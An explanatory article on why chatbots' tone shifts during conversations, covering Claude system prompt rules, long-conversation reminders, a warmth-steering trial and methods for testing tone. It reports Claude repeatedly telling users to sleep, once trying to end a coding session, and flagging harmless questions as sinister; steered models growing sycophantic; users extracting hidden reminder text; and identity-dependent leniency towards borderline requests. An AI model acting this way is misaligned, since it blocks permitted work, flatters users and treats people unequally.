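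The wording of a system prompt can affect even the jokes in a reply. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes a sample request for a child's birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. In the sample reply, Claude says it can't draw Sonic and offers "a grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. When Willison sent Claude the same request, it offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. A parent who didn't know about the prompt might well have thought Claude had just made up the idea. The published prompts don't show how reliably Claude follows the more general rules.

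### An invented conversation under the rules

Suppose a user of Claude Fable 5.1 is leaving a rented flat and begins, "Please compare three ways of moving my furniture." Claude may use a list when the content has enough parts for one to help, so it gives a hired van, a removal firm and a shared lorry as bullet points with prices, in a businesslike tone.

The user picks the van, then mentions dreading the move because their best friend lives downstairs. The rule about personal chats now applies, so Claude drops the bullet points and writes, "That's a hard person to move away from. Will you still be close enough to visit?" The rule applies to any user who brings up something personal, so the change in tone isn't evidence that the news about the friend touched Claude.

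Next the user swears four times about the landlord, who has kept the deposit. Claude may now swear a little too, and answers, "That's a damn cheap trick." This is the most casual point in the conversation. The user then sends a laughing emoji. Under the Opus 4.5 prompt, Claude could use an emoji in its next reply, but not in the one after that unless the user sent another. The Fable 5.1 prompt has no emoji rule, so whether Claude used one would depend on its training and on how closely it copies the user.

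Then the user asks how to get into the landlord's office at night and take the money back. The conversation has become risky, which calls for a shorter reply, and a refusal calls for plain sentences. Claude writes, "I can't help you break in, but I can help you claim the deposit." The prompt allows a conversational tone even in refusals, so the reply need not be cold, though it might seem cold after several chatty ones.

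The user settles for a letter. Claude writes a formal demand for payment and adds that it isn't a lawyer, as the prompt requires for legal questions. When the user writes, "That's everything, thanks," Claude answers, "Good luck with the move," because it should respect the user's wish to stop and not try to prompt another message.

To the user, Claude may have seemed to open up, take offence at the idea of a burglary, turn formal and then be in a hurry to leave. The rules and the user's messages are enough to explain this, but they don't determine every reply. The prompt doesn't define how much swearing is "a lot" or when a conversation feels "off", so Claude has to judge. A long and friendly history could in principle affect that judgement, for example by making an odd request seem more innocent.

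### Rules that depend on earlier messages

Some rules explicitly tell Claude to treat a user differently because of something earlier in the conversation. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise figures on nutrition, diet or exercise anywhere else in that conversation. If someone has talked about skipping meals for days and later asks how many calories are in a sandwich, Claude may answer vaguely, though it would give a new user a number. After Fable 5.1 refuses to reproduce a song's lyrics, it should keep refusing reworded versions of the request. After a refusal on child-safety grounds, it should treat every later request in the conversation with extreme caution.

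This extra caution can look a lot like lost trust, and the user's history does cause it. But a single message can trigger such a rule, however long the user has been talking with Claude. The rules also refer to the current conversation, so a new conversation would normally start without the caution unless Claude's memory carried the information over.

### Changes up to November 2026

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a much newer prompt, dated 9 November 2026. The table compares it with the Fable 5.1 prompt and two earlier ones, including the April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's archive.

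| Rule | Opus 4.5, January 2026 | Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Opus 5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji only on request or after the user's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Swearing only on request or if the user swears a lot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter replies if the conversation feels risky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No bullet points in refusals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
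| No formatting at all in friendly or emotional chats | No | No | Yes | No |

The columns describe four different models, so a missing rule doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic changed its mind. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to behave that way without being told. The Fable 5.1 prompt's ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" may be temporary. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) suspects that the habit of using these words was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late. Anthropic could drop the ban once training had removed the habit, and users would notice no difference.

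The Opus 5 prompt also has rules that the Fable 5.1 prompt lacks. Claude should generally not quote or paraphrase the user's messages back to them, since this can seem rude. It should ask no more than one question per reply. When someone is in distress, it should put their wellbeing ahead of the task, because even a fluent, relevant answer can do harm. If a user mentions a crisis while asking for help with a spreadsheet, Claude may therefore stop talking about the spreadsheet. These rules were already in the version of 30 October.

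Changes of this kind can make a shift in tone more noticeable. The Fable 5 prompt, which Breunig prints next to its successor, discouraged lists even in reports and technical explanations. Fable 5.1 may use them wherever they help, except in friendly, personal or emotional chats. If a user moves from discussing a budget to discussing a break-up, the layout of the model's replies is now more likely to change too. Breunig approves of the new rule and partly blames the old one for Fable 5's habit of packing short, curt points into dense paragraphs.

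Anthropic also removed a passage about dependence on Claude. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude was never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or say it wanted them to continue, and it was to avoid repeating that it was willing to talk. The Fable 5.1 prompt drops these rules but still requires Claude to respect a user's wish to leave. Breunig would like to see the data behind the deletion, and suggests that the old rule may have made conversations end too abruptly or, at worst, may have led people to use Claude less. Either way, a user who first heard "I'm here whenever you want to talk" in September 2026 could have taken it as new affection, when Anthropic had just deleted the rule against it.

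Claude can also switch models partway through a chat, as ChatGPT did with its safety routing. According to the Opus 5 prompt, some questions sent to Fable models in areas such as cybersecurity go to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. The reply then comes from a model with different training and somewhat different tone rules. Anthropic gives Opus 5 an explanation it can share with confused users.

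### Reminders added during a conversation

After a conversation has started, Anthropic may send Claude a reminder or warning if a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, flags something or another condition is met. Anthropic names six of these reminders and warnings. Going by the names, one is for long conversations, and others concern images, cybersecurity, ethics and intellectual property. The published prompts don't include their text.

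Anthropic promises that these messages will never reduce Claude's restrictions. It also warns Claude to be careful with text in tags within the user's message, since a user could write a fake reminder and claim it came from Anthropic. If Anthropic keeps its promise, a hidden reminder is a plausible explanation when Claude suddenly becomes cautious, but is unlikely to be the reason it becomes more intimate.

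The long-conversation reminder is text that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. In the Opus 4.5 prompt of 24 November 2025, Anthropic explained that "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations". In the version of 18 January 2026, Anthropic dropped that admission and wrote only that the reminder helps Claude remember its instructions. Both versions instruct Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue as normal.

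The reminder's purpose is sensible, because models tend to follow opening instructions less closely as a conversation grows. It appears at the end of the context, just before Claude replies, which should make it more effective but could also make the change in tone abrupt.

### The complaints of August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, users reported that Claude turned from an enthusiastic partner into a critic partway through long chats. They blamed the long-conversation reminder, and some posted what they said was its text, extracted from Claude. Anthropic didn't release this text, and a model can misquote its context or invent parts of it.

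Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes several of the user-extracted passages. According to these, Claude should never open a reply by praising a question or idea. It should examine theories critically instead of automatically agreeing, and give honest feedback even when the user hopes for something else. If it notices signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. A longer user-extracted copy also restricts emoji and requires Claude to break character in role-play when necessary for the user's wellbeing.

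Anthropic certainly wrote much of this wording. The rules on praise, emoji, critical evaluation and psychosis appear almost word for word in the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic dates to 5 August 2025. This match alone doesn't prove that the reminder contained the same rules, because a model asked for hidden text might recite its system prompt instead. However, Fitzgerald says users could see the reminder in the app's display of Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic's later prompts confirm the reminder's name and where it appears.

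If the extracted text is accurate, the reminder largely repeated rules that Opus 4.1 had been given before the user's first message. The enthusiasm that users missed may have been a gradual departure from those rules, which the reminder then corrected. But the August prompt also includes an instruction to use a natural, warm and empathetic tone in casual and emotional chats, and the extracted copy of the reminder omits it. Repeating the critical rules at the end of the context without the warm ones could easily make Claude colder than the full prompt was meant to make it.

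Fitzgerald argues that the reminder felt like surveillance and made people doubt their own thinking. One user he quotes complained that long chats always became "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders* describes a night in September 2025 when Claude dropped a companion character and suggested professional help. It also repeats a second-hand claim that Anthropic later softened the reminder. These are personal accounts and don't show how many long chats went wrong.

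Fitzgerald's description sometimes goes further than the text he quotes. He says Claude received instructions to treat long engagement as inherently suspicious, but the quoted passage on mental health applies only if Claude notices signs of illness. Still, users were understandably upset. Someone who has spent three hours on a theory with an encouraging partner may reasonably feel betrayed when that partner then lists the theory's flaws and suggests talking to a professional.

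An encouraging chat model can be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. In a conversation simulated by Lu and colleagues, Qwen called a user a pioneer despite the worries of the user's relatives. These rules should prevent such exchanges. They can start innocently and become worrying only later, so it makes sense to repeat the rules in long chats. But most long chats are harmless, and a reminder triggered by length alone would reach those too.

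Fitzgerald wants safety measures to work invisibly, through training or behind the scenes. He also wants users to be clearly told about any change in behaviour and to consent before it happens, which is hard to reconcile with invisibility. ChatGPT's subscribers were angry about a change that OpenAI had made hard to notice. If the reminder had been hidden, Claude's users might not have seen its text, but they would have had even more reason to think that Claude itself had turned against them.

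Anthropic's published rules have since changed in ways that fit the complaints, although Anthropic doesn't give the complaints as the reason. In August 2025, it instructed Claude to remain vigilant for "escalating detachment from reality" even if a conversation began harmlessly. By the November prompt for Opus 4.5, Anthropic was asking for "a consistent approach of care" throughout the conversation and had added that reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality. That prompt also lacks the rule against opening with praise and the passage on evaluating theories critically.

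The Fable 5.1 prompt goes further, with instructions to avoid making claims about a user's mental state or motives. If Claude becomes concerned about someone's mental health, it should raise this kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation". This might prevent some of the arguments about Claude's own behaviour that users had complained of. The published prompts don't make clear whether the reminder itself has changed in the same way.

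### What remains unpublished

The published Fable 5.1 prompt also leaves out the tool for ending a conversation. The Fable 5 prompt had instructed Claude to give an abusive user one warning before using it. But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model said that it first tries several times to redirect the user, then gives a clear warning, and ends the chat only if the abuse continues. It attributed this procedure to one of the unpublished blocks that Anthropic adds to the prompt.

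Anthropic removed the emoji rule from the published part of the newest prompts, but an unpublished block could still contain a similar rule. Users can also set their own tone preferences, which become part of the instructions.

The published prompts cover only Anthropic's own chat apps. Anthropic points out that they don't apply to products other companies build on Claude through its programming interface, and Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its work tools, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. If Claude becomes guarded in another company's companion app, the relevant rule may be in that company's prompt, which users will probably never see.

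## Claude's bedtime messages, and why people read tone as a sign of a relationship

In the spring of 2026, many users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed, sometimes in the morning. Some thought this was considerate. The messages sounded like concern for one person, but Claude sent them to many people.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that over several months, Claude had told hundreds of people on Reddit to get some sleep. Some messages were a plain "get some rest", while others were more personal and sympathetic. Claude often repeated itself, telling one user, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight". Some users called the reminders "thoughtful". Others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user said that at around 8:30 in the morning, Claude would often suggest getting some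 rest and continuing "in the morning".

PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) dates the bedtime messages to March or earlier and says they affected models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7. After Claude tried to end one user's late-night coding session, the user complained of "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool. People tried telling Claude to stop or adding a standing instruction against such comments, which worked for some but not others.

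Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. So Anthropic apparently hadn't designed the messages as a feature, but McAllister didn't say what caused them.

### Possible causes

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may be repeating a phrase that appeared in similar situations in its training data. This fits Claude's mistakes about the time. People who have worked together for hours tend to say good night when they stop, so a long working session could make Claude more likely to say it, even during the day.

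The model may also have trouble telling that a night has passed. If a user stops at midnight and returns at 8:30, the new message comes straight after the old one in the context. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), a French page with the system prompt in English, includes a slot for the current date and time. If the software filled that slot only when the chat began, the model would still have last night's time in the morning. But the page doesn't specify how often the slot is updated, and Opus 5 is newer than the models in the reports.

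Robinette and colleagues found that models also tend to follow the pattern of their own earlier replies, which could be why someone gets three bedtime messages in one night.

However, other chat models also learned from human good nights, and these complaints were about Claude, so post-training may have made the difference. Anthropic says it trains Claude for sensitive conversations using rewards that reflect both people's feedback and its own ideas about Claude's ideal character. If training rewarded concern for tired or unhappy users, the habit could have spread to users who were neither. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

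Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI research lab, suggested that a hidden system prompt might be responsible. The published prompts offer only weak support for this. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 asks for consistent care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing" but doesn't mention sleep, and Anthropic kept that wording in November. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) highlights the main changes for one of the affected models, none of which concerns sleep. The complaints also began before Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April.

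A general request for care could still encourage remarks about bedtime. A more specific instruction could also be in the long-conversation reminder or in the other parts of the prompt that, as Willison found, Anthropic doesn't publish. But if a line about sleep were the cause, Anthropic could have deleted it that day. McAllister's hope of a fix in future models makes more sense if the habit came from training.

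Derikiants also proposed that Claude says good night when its context window is nearly full. The repeated messages count against this, since a user who gets a third one was able to continue after the first two. The software may have made room by summarising older messages, but the reports don't say how long the conversations were. Length could matter even when the context window has plenty of room, because a very long conversation resembles one that is about to end.

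Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power, but no one has produced evidence for this. Quiroz-Gutierrez considers it unlikely because Claude has no information about a person's usage and Anthropic had recently made a deal for much more computing capacity. Neither argument is decisive, since Claude can see how long the current conversation is and a recent deal doesn't rule out a shortage in March. But message limits would restrict use far more reliably than bedtime messages, and users who reply to object use more computing power.

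Anthropic later released a feature for people who want to spend less time with Claude. Engadget's *How to use Claude's Reflect dashboard* describes break reminders and quiet hours that users set for themselves, whereas the bedtime messages came whether or not users had asked for them.

### What it takes to find the cause of a verbal habit

All these explanations are guesses, though a trained habit fits the reports best. OpenAI had much better evidence when it investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the model's launch.

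A later analysis showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per reply, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal it had used to train this personality tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem. During training, mentions grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had probably spread from one personality to the model's general style.

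The public has only anecdotes about the bedtime messages. Anthropic could make similar comparisons if it has suitable records, for example by checking whether the messages became more common at a particular stage of training.

It is unclear whether newer Claude models still tell people to go to bed. The complaints described here concern models up to Opus 4.7. The July prompt has no rule about sleep, but Anthropic may have removed the habit through training or left it alone. A fix can also take more than one model generation to arrive. GPT-5.5 still tended to mention goblins because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

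### Why the messages sound like care

Among people, "go to bed" is decent evidence of concern. Suppose a colleague who cares about you would say it on 30% of late nights, and one who doesn't would say it on 3%. Hearing it then raises the odds that your colleague cares tenfold. If a chat model says it in 30% of long sessions regardless of who the user is, hearing it doesn't change the odds, so the message contains no information about how the model regards that user. It is still hard to hear the message differently from a colleague's, because the words are the same.

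If Claude suggests sleep without regard to the time, it will still often be right by accident, because many people have long sessions at night. Someone who is exhausted at 2 a.m. may feel that Claude noticed. A user who gets the same message at 8:30 in the morning is much more likely to realise that Claude hadn't noticed how tired they were.

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began to develop in the 1970s, helps explain why smaller changes in tone have a similar effect. In this theory, people adjust their speech and manner to each other, often without noticing, and listeners interpret these adjustments. Speaking more like the other person tends to reduce social distance, so it can signal liking or a wish to belong, while speaking less like them can signal distance or disapproval. If a doctor who has been joking with a patient suddenly switches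 to clinical language, the patient will probably wonder why.

How listeners interpret the change depends on the motive they assume. A visitor who picks up the local accent may seem friendly to one resident and mocking to another. The theory also covers people who adjust too much, such as a nurse who speaks slowly and loudly to every elderly patient. The nurse may mean well, but a patient with perfect hearing will find it patronising. Similarly, some users found the bedtime messages kind, while others felt lectured.

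Blevins found that ChatGPT copied its users' wording more than people usually copy each other's. By these standards, that would suggest it liked them a lot, but a text predictor can converge on someone's style without wanting their approval. When the copying stops because the topic has changed or a rule applies, the user may feel that the model has withdrawn, though this change has just as little to do with them.

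Knowing that the other party is a machine doesn't necessarily prevent such reactions. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and their colleagues ran experiments on whether people apply social rules to computers. In one, participants who had worked with a computer tutor rated it more positively when they gave their ratings on the same computer than when they used a different computer or a paper questionnaire, as if sparing its feelings. In another, people revealed more about themselves to a computer that had first revealed something about itself, such as that it rarely got to run at full speed.

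Nass and Moon argued that people respond to a few social cues automatically, without considering whether social rules apply to a computer. They didn't think the participants believed that computers had feelings. The computers in the experiments displayed simple, scripted text. A chat model that remembers a user's deadline and tells them to sleep gives many more cues.

### Turning a model's warmth up and down

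If people respond to such cues, a developer should be able to create the impression of a relationship by changing how a model writes, without giving it any information about the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two large randomised trials with British adults.

They trained a steering vector for Llama 3.1 70B on pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking replies showed personality, humour and simulated emotion, claimed human experiences, gradually revealed things about the speaker, and expressed interest in the user. During a conversation, the software added λ times this vector to the activations at one layer, the same kind of steering that Lu and colleagues used with the Assistant Axis. The researchers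 used five settings of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the normal model) to +1 (intensely warm and sociable).

A system prompt could also have set the style, but users can often talk a model out of following one. When simulated users demanded a different style, such as that of a close friend, the prompted models' style shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's style shifted by less than 0.25 points, though it was tested at slightly stronger settings than those used in the trials.

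In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a setting and a topic, either personal matters or British politics. For some people, also chosen at random, the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people took part in a separate single-session trial. The table shows how much higher the main trial's average ratings were for the two warm settings than for the two cold ones.

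| Participants' ratings (0–100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

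The model's style was randomly assigned before the first conversation, so it couldn't have been a response to anything the participant did. People who got a warm setting still felt better understood. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, but the warm settings shifted their view considerably towards friend.

Memory raised the friend rating by only 3.0 points, about a fifth as much as warmth did, even though participants noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their earlier conversations, they gave an average rating of 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without. Among people whose model had no memory, the warm settings still seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the cold ones. So a model's manner can contribute to a user's feeling that it knows them, even when it has kept nothing from their earlier chats.

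The changes over time don't look much like a developing friendship either. The friend ratings changed little after the first week. Participants' ratings of how understood they felt fell by an average of 1.7 points per week over the month, and fell faster with warmer models. If participants felt understood because the model was gradually getting to know them, those ratings should have risen, at least for people whose model had memory.

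Attachment did grow in one respect, as sadness at the end of each week rose by an average of 1.9 points per week. It rose more steeply with the warmer models, although most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same period, warm models became less engaging and cold ones became more engaging. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person followed this pattern. A month with a warm model had no discernible effect on participants' emotional or social health.

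Attachment and the friend ratings peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because intense friendliness from a machine is off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models on the same kind of behaviour and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to λ = 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already on the warm side, not far from the setting with the strongest effect.

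At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other settings. That version had been cold all month, so its tone hadn't suddenly changed, but its formal answer to a goodbye still seems to have hurt some people.

The trials changed what the model said as well as its tone, for example by having it claim human experiences or reveal things about itself. Relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests over a slightly wider range of settings, its average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest to 88.6% at the warmest. Some participants may therefore have felt understood because the model agreed with them. But a model needs no information about a user to agree with them or to invent experiences.

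### Users' own accounts

People also read a cooler tone as a sign of withdrawal. Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, saw Claude as a collaborative partner because it followed long, detailed threads so well. In the summer of 2026, Grush found that it increasingly misread harmless questions as sinister or controversial, and wondered, perhaps half-jokingly, whether it had "gotten sick of my pointless questions". Grush blames the latest models, and saw similar complaints from other users. A new version is a better explanation than boredom, since boredom with one person's questions wouldn't explain why others complained in the same few weeks.

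Other accounts are harder to dismiss because their writers report a repeatable change. Raeva, a psychological counsellor who also works in quality assurance, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum about long conversations with several models. When Raeva is calm, curious and undemanding, and brings no particular task, the replies often become more nuanced and reflective and seem less like a performance. Sometimes it even feels to Raeva as if the model appreciates being "seen". Raeva says this happens consistently, but makes no claim about consciousness and calls these observations early and personal. Raeva also asks how to test the effect properly.

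There is no reason to doubt that Raeva's conversations go this way. A slow, thoughtful message is likely to get a similar reply. The lack of a task probably matters too, because it gives the model more room to reflect. The topic could also account for much of the change if the conversations turned to painful feelings or the model's inner experience. In Lu and colleagues' study, those subjects drew models furthest from the assistant persona.

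The effect is repeatable, which is good evidence that this way of writing influences the replies. Repeatability doesn't show that trust or appreciation is involved, since an effect of wording or topic would be just as repeatable. If the change also appears early in new chats with memory switched off, shared history can't be the cause, and a stranger who wrote the same way should get the same kind of reply.

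Raeva also knew how each conversation had gone when judging the replies, and the post gives no count of calm conversations in which nothing changed. Someone who hopes for a more genuine exchange may notice the reflective answers and forget the dull ones. Mood had no detected effect on the models' style in the experiment with frustrated speakers, but that experiment didn't use open conversations like Raeva's, so both findings can be right.

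In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports often finding Opus 4.7 sycophantic, while many people with other attitudes towards it reported that it was hostile. One suggestion in the post is that the model knew who Mowshowitz was. This is possible, but a model can recognise a well-known writer without having a relationship with them, and these users probably also made different requests and worded them differently.

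## How the cases differ, and how to tell one cause from another

A guarded reply after an hour of friendly ones could come from a safety rule, a different model or a change of subject, and the reply alone is rarely enough to tell which. It helps to know when the tone changed, whether it changes back, and what else changes with it. The table gives the usual pattern for each cause.

| Cause | Onset | Reverses with the next message? | What it follows | In a fresh chat |
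|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the user's wording | From the first reply | Largely, if the user's style changes | The user's style | Returns if the user writes the same way |
| Drift with the topic | Often as soon as the topic changes | Largely, if the topic changes back | Topic | Returns with the topic |
| Fading instructions | Usually gradual | No, unless someone repeats the instruction | Length and the style of earlier replies | Disappears at first |
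| New version trained for approval | Sudden | No | None of these | Remains |
| Safety routing | Sudden | Usually | Sensitive topics | Returns if a message triggers it |
| Written tone rule | Sudden | Depends on the rule | Whatever the rule mentions | Returns with the trigger |
| Reminder in long chats | Sudden | Not necessarily | Length | Disappears at first |
| Stored notes | From the first reply | No | Content of the notes | Remains while memory is on |
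| Chance | Sudden | Often | Nothing | Varies |
| Relational adaptation, if it occurs | Probably gradual | Probably not | Shared history | Remains only if notes carry the history |

The last row is a prediction of what familiarity would look like if it affected the replies.

Some of these causes are hard to tell apart within one chat. Talk about grief can lead to both topic drift and safety routing, but drift tends to make the voice more intimate, while routing makes it more guarded. Fading instructions and growing familiarity could both change the tone slowly, and the change could persist after the subject changes. Starting a new chat with memory on can distinguish these two causes, because the opening instruction regains its full effect, whereas familiarity should carry over if the memory notes record it.

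### Tests on a single conversation

All the tests compare replies, which vary by chance, so it is best to start by generating each reply several times. Suppose a model answers a certain message warmly 30% of the time, whatever came before it. If a user tries the message once with the earlier conversation and once without, there is still a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the first reply will be warm and the second won't.

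The simplest comparison is to send the last message alone, in a new chat with memory off. If the reply is just as warm, the message was enough to produce the warmth, and a stranger who sent it would probably have got a similar reply. This should happen often if other models resemble those Lu and colleagues studied, in which the latest message largely predicted how close a reply was to the assistant persona. If the reply is cooler, something earlier in the chat mattered, but that could as easily be the subject, the user's slang or the model's own replies as trust. The test doesn't work for messages that make little sense alone, such as "So what do I tell her?"

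To test whether memory is making the tone warmer, the user can send the same opening message in two new chats, one with memory on and one with it off. Turning memory off in an existing chat isn't enough, because the transcript is still in the context. If the warmth depends on memory, the user can then read the saved notes, which may contain a request for an informal tone.

If the app shows which model wrote each reply, the user can also check whether it changed. A different model is a good explanation for a sudden change in tone. The same name on both replies is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the provider may have updated the model or inserted a reminder.

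Changing one emotional message shows how much that message matters. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) changed only one word. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 two versions of a message from someone planning a wedding anniversary party, one saying the marriage had lately been "really hard" and the other "really good". Just before the reply, the model's internal representation of happiness was much stronger in the "good" version. So a single word can change a model's internal state before it replies, even with no earlier conversation.

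If a user edits an emotional message in a long chat, later replies may still reflect the original version, so the tester should delete those replies and have the model answer the same user messages again. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this kind of replay in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* to study how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. When they replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", five models' scores on tasks such as coding and mathematics rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale of 0 to 1.

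Two of their controls would also be useful in a test of tone. In a smaller set of conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same as with the short version (0.068 and 0.069), so it didn't come from shortening the history. With one model, they also replayed conversations without edits, since a second attempt can differ by chance, and the edited versions still did better.

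### Continuing from another account

A user can also paste the same transcript into a different account. If the tone stays the same, nothing tied to the original account is needed to explain it. If the tone changes, the model isn't necessarily responding to the absence of a user it knew, because an account can add its own text to the context. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues note in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the email address of the user's Anthropic account in the context.

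Researchers tested whether a user's identity affects Claude by giving it the same tasks from 280 supposed users, who were well-known AI figures, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities outside AI, and ordinary Americans. Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary Americans. The drop was 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious.

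None of the supposed users had talked with the model before, so earlier conversations can't explain these differences. Claude probably learned about the well-known people in training. This somewhat supports the suggestion that a model responded differently to Zvi Mowshowitz because it could identify him.

In its reasoning, Claude also rarely mentioned who the user was. Another model checked the available reasoning and found an explicit mention in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). Comparing a model's replies is therefore a better way to find out why its tone changed than asking it or reading its reasoning.

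### Swapping the history

Sending the last message alone removes the whole history. A history swap is more selective, because it replaces only the user's past messages with a stranger's in the same style. The model should write new replies to the stranger's messages, since its old replies would not match them. If the tester invents the replies instead, the model may treat the history as fake and not respond to it normally. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, studied whether models can tell when someone has edited or inserted their earlier messages. Models sometimes disown such text.

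When a test swaps a user's history for a stranger's, the stranger's topics also have to match the user's. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorted news articles into categories with the help of a user's past articles. It was right 79.4% of the time with the user's own history and 69.2% with a random stranger's. That ten-point gap exaggerates the value of a personal history, because the stranger wasn't matched by topic.

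Most of that gap came from the topics. It shrank to 3.6 points when the random stranger's history was replaced with a similar user's. With a history assembled from other people's articles, matched for category and similar in content, the gap was 0.9 points, which could be chance. Romanova and colleagues also trained a version without any history, which was right 77.1% of the time. The random stranger's history had therefore made the system less accurate, and most of the ten-point gap came from this loss rather than from the benefit of the user's own history.

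Tone could also be misleading. If the user has been writing about a bereavement and a stranger about a software bug, the model may answer the next message differently because of the subject alone.

A user's own history can still contain useful information. *APeB* (2026) tested three models on identifying which product a shopper had bought in 500 sessions. Compared with having no history, the shopper's own history improved the models' accuracy substantially, while a stranger's history of the same length changed it little. But what people buy depends on their tastes, and a model can use information about someone's tastes without having any attitude towards that person.

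People who rate replies for warmth should not see the conversation histories. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) reports that the same weak role-play reply looked worse to a judge when it followed a high-quality conversation, because the contrast was sharper. Users are even less suited to judging their own chats, because in Kirk and colleagues' trials, warmth alone made models seem more personalised.

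An experiment can also vary the interviewer's warmth and the conversation history separately. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) used this design in 200 interviews with AI models. The interviewer was either supportive or restrained, and the questions came either in one continuous conversation or each in a new chat. A similar design would suit Raeva's question about calm, undemanding conversations because it could show whether the manner of the questions matters without the shared history.

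### An example with invented numbers

Suppose someone who has confided in a model for a year writes, "I got the job," and the model replies with delight. To find out why, a tester puts the same message after six different conversation histories and generates 400 replies for each. Raters who can't see the histories score the warmth of each reply from 0 to 10.

| What comes before "I got the job" | Average warmth |
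|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2 |
| Neutral text as long as the user's history | 5.4 |
| A random stranger's history | 5.9 |
| A stranger's history with the same style and topics, but no sign of trust | 7.6 |
| The same stranger's history, with a year of confidences added | 8.0 |
| The user's own history | 8.1 |

The user's history adds 2.9 points of warmth, and length explains only 0.2 of them. The user gets 8.1, while a random stranger gets 5.9. Most of that 2.2-point difference comes from topic and style, because a stranger who writes about job hunting in the user's style gets 7.6. The signs of trust add another 0.4 points, and being this particular user adds 0.1. A tester who tried only the random stranger might attribute the whole difference to the relationship.

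If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two averages is

1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/400) ≈ 0.21

The 0.4 difference is probably real, but the 0.1 difference could be chance. With only 40 replies per history, the margin of error would be 0.66, and neither difference would be detectable. But more replies can't make up for an unusual choice of stranger, so a proper study would need many users and many strangers.

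The 0.4 difference might still not come from trust, because confidences also contain facts. If the user has confided that the job would let them move closer to a sick parent, that fact alone could make the model sound more delighted. To rule this out, the tester would have to put the same facts in both versions of the stranger's history and check whether the difference remained.

### A study of relational stance

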